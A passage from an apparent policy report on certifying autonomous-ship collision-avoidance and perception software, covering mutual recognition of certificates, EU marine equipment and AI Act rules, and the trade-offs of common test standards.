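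Britain accepted Norway's certificate because the two countries' guidance follows the same IMO principles. The British agency first reviewed the concept, risk management and verification work, as AGCC's *Reach Subsea receives Letter of Approval for UK operations* reports, and found the vessel at least as safe as IMO rules require. Accepting a foreign certificate avoids duplicate tests, but any gap in the original evidence carries over. A vessel that has worked at a gas field far offshore has probably met few open boats, which are much more common near the coast. The receiving country should therefore ask for results by type of object and compare them with the traffic in its own waters.

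Australia issued its own certificates for a sister vessel, Reach Remote 2. They cover the vessel, its remote operations centre and the operator's procedures, according to Offshore Energy's *Reach Subsea cleared to operate in Australian waters*.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Marine Equipment Directive of 2014 covers equipment that international rules require a flag state to approve, such as a ship's radar. An independent body tests the design against a listed standard, and the manufacturer may add the EU mark once it has also completed the production checks. DNV (2025) acted as the independent body in certifying a Furuno radar, and an agreement with the United States lets the approval count there too.

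Perception software does not fit this route well, because there is no binding international standard for testing an electronic lookout on cargo ships. The radar can carry the EU mark, but the flag state must make its own assessment of the software that interprets the radar's echoes. In exceptional circumstances, the directive also lets a flag state accept innovative equipment outside the normal procedure, if trials or other evidence satisfy it that the equipment meets the directive's aims.

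The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of marine equipment that needs an independent assessment. But as adopted, the Act does not apply most of its high-risk duties directly to such equipment. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and robustness into account when it sets technical standards under the Marine Equipment Directive.

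NI692 labels its example navigation system "high risk", and the programme of the Electric and Hybrid Marine World Expo describes the note as aligned with the Act. The label does not by itself create a legal test for a ship's detector. Software that is not part of any listed equipment may fall outside the high-risk class, which would leave the decision with the flag state. This could change when the MASS Code becomes binding, because the Commission could then add electronic lookouts to the list.

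### Would detailed common standards help?

Consistency is the best argument for fixed assessment criteria. Kokubun reports that developers of the Japanese route planners wanted to avoid cases in which experts disagreed about the same results. A company can't design to a requirement that changes with the panel of experts assessing it, and judgments could differ even more between two flag states.

Common standards would also help small firms. In DNV's *SMM 2024* (2024), a vice president at Reach Remote describes having "no rules to steer towards". Avikus and DNV worked for more than three years to define safety requirements and a way of checking them. At €800 a day each, two engineers working full-time for three years would cost more than €1 million. Avikus's parent company, HD Hyundai, can afford that, but a company of ten people probably can't.

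The argument against detailed rules is that they freeze technology. Hiroyuki Yamada (2026), a former director of IMO's Marine Safety Division, describes a general move at IMO from detailed prescription to goals that leave room for technical change. For example, if the Finnish proposal of at least 70 pixels per degree became binding, every developer would have to use cameras of that resolution, even those whose radar detects a boat before their cameras do.

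Developers may also tune their software to the test. Japan's 84 basic encounters are public, and all eight planners passed. We can't tell from the pass rate alone whether they are good planners or were tuned to the list. Scenarios from the ship's own waters reduce this risk because they differ from route to route.

Kokubun expects automatic assessment to make the manoeuvres of autonomous ships more uniform by 2040. Uniform steering could be an advantage because other crews can predict what the ship will do. Uniform perception would be more dangerous because, if every developer trained for the same public test, many ships could miss the same type of canoe, and a second autonomous ship nearby would be no more likely to notice it.

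Most of these objections apply to standards for sensors and to fixed lists of test objects. They are much weaker against a measurement standard, which would define "encounter", "late detection" and "false alarm" and specify how testers record visibility and waves. The standard could also include public rules for choosing test boats, while the assessor keeps the chosen boats secret. Developers could still use any sensor, and regulators could rely more on approvals from other countries.

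Governments can wait to set a common maximum miss rate until more trials have measured miss rates, but they need common definitions first. If one flag state counts a boat detected at 600 metres as a success and another counts it as a miss, nobody will be able to combine their records later.
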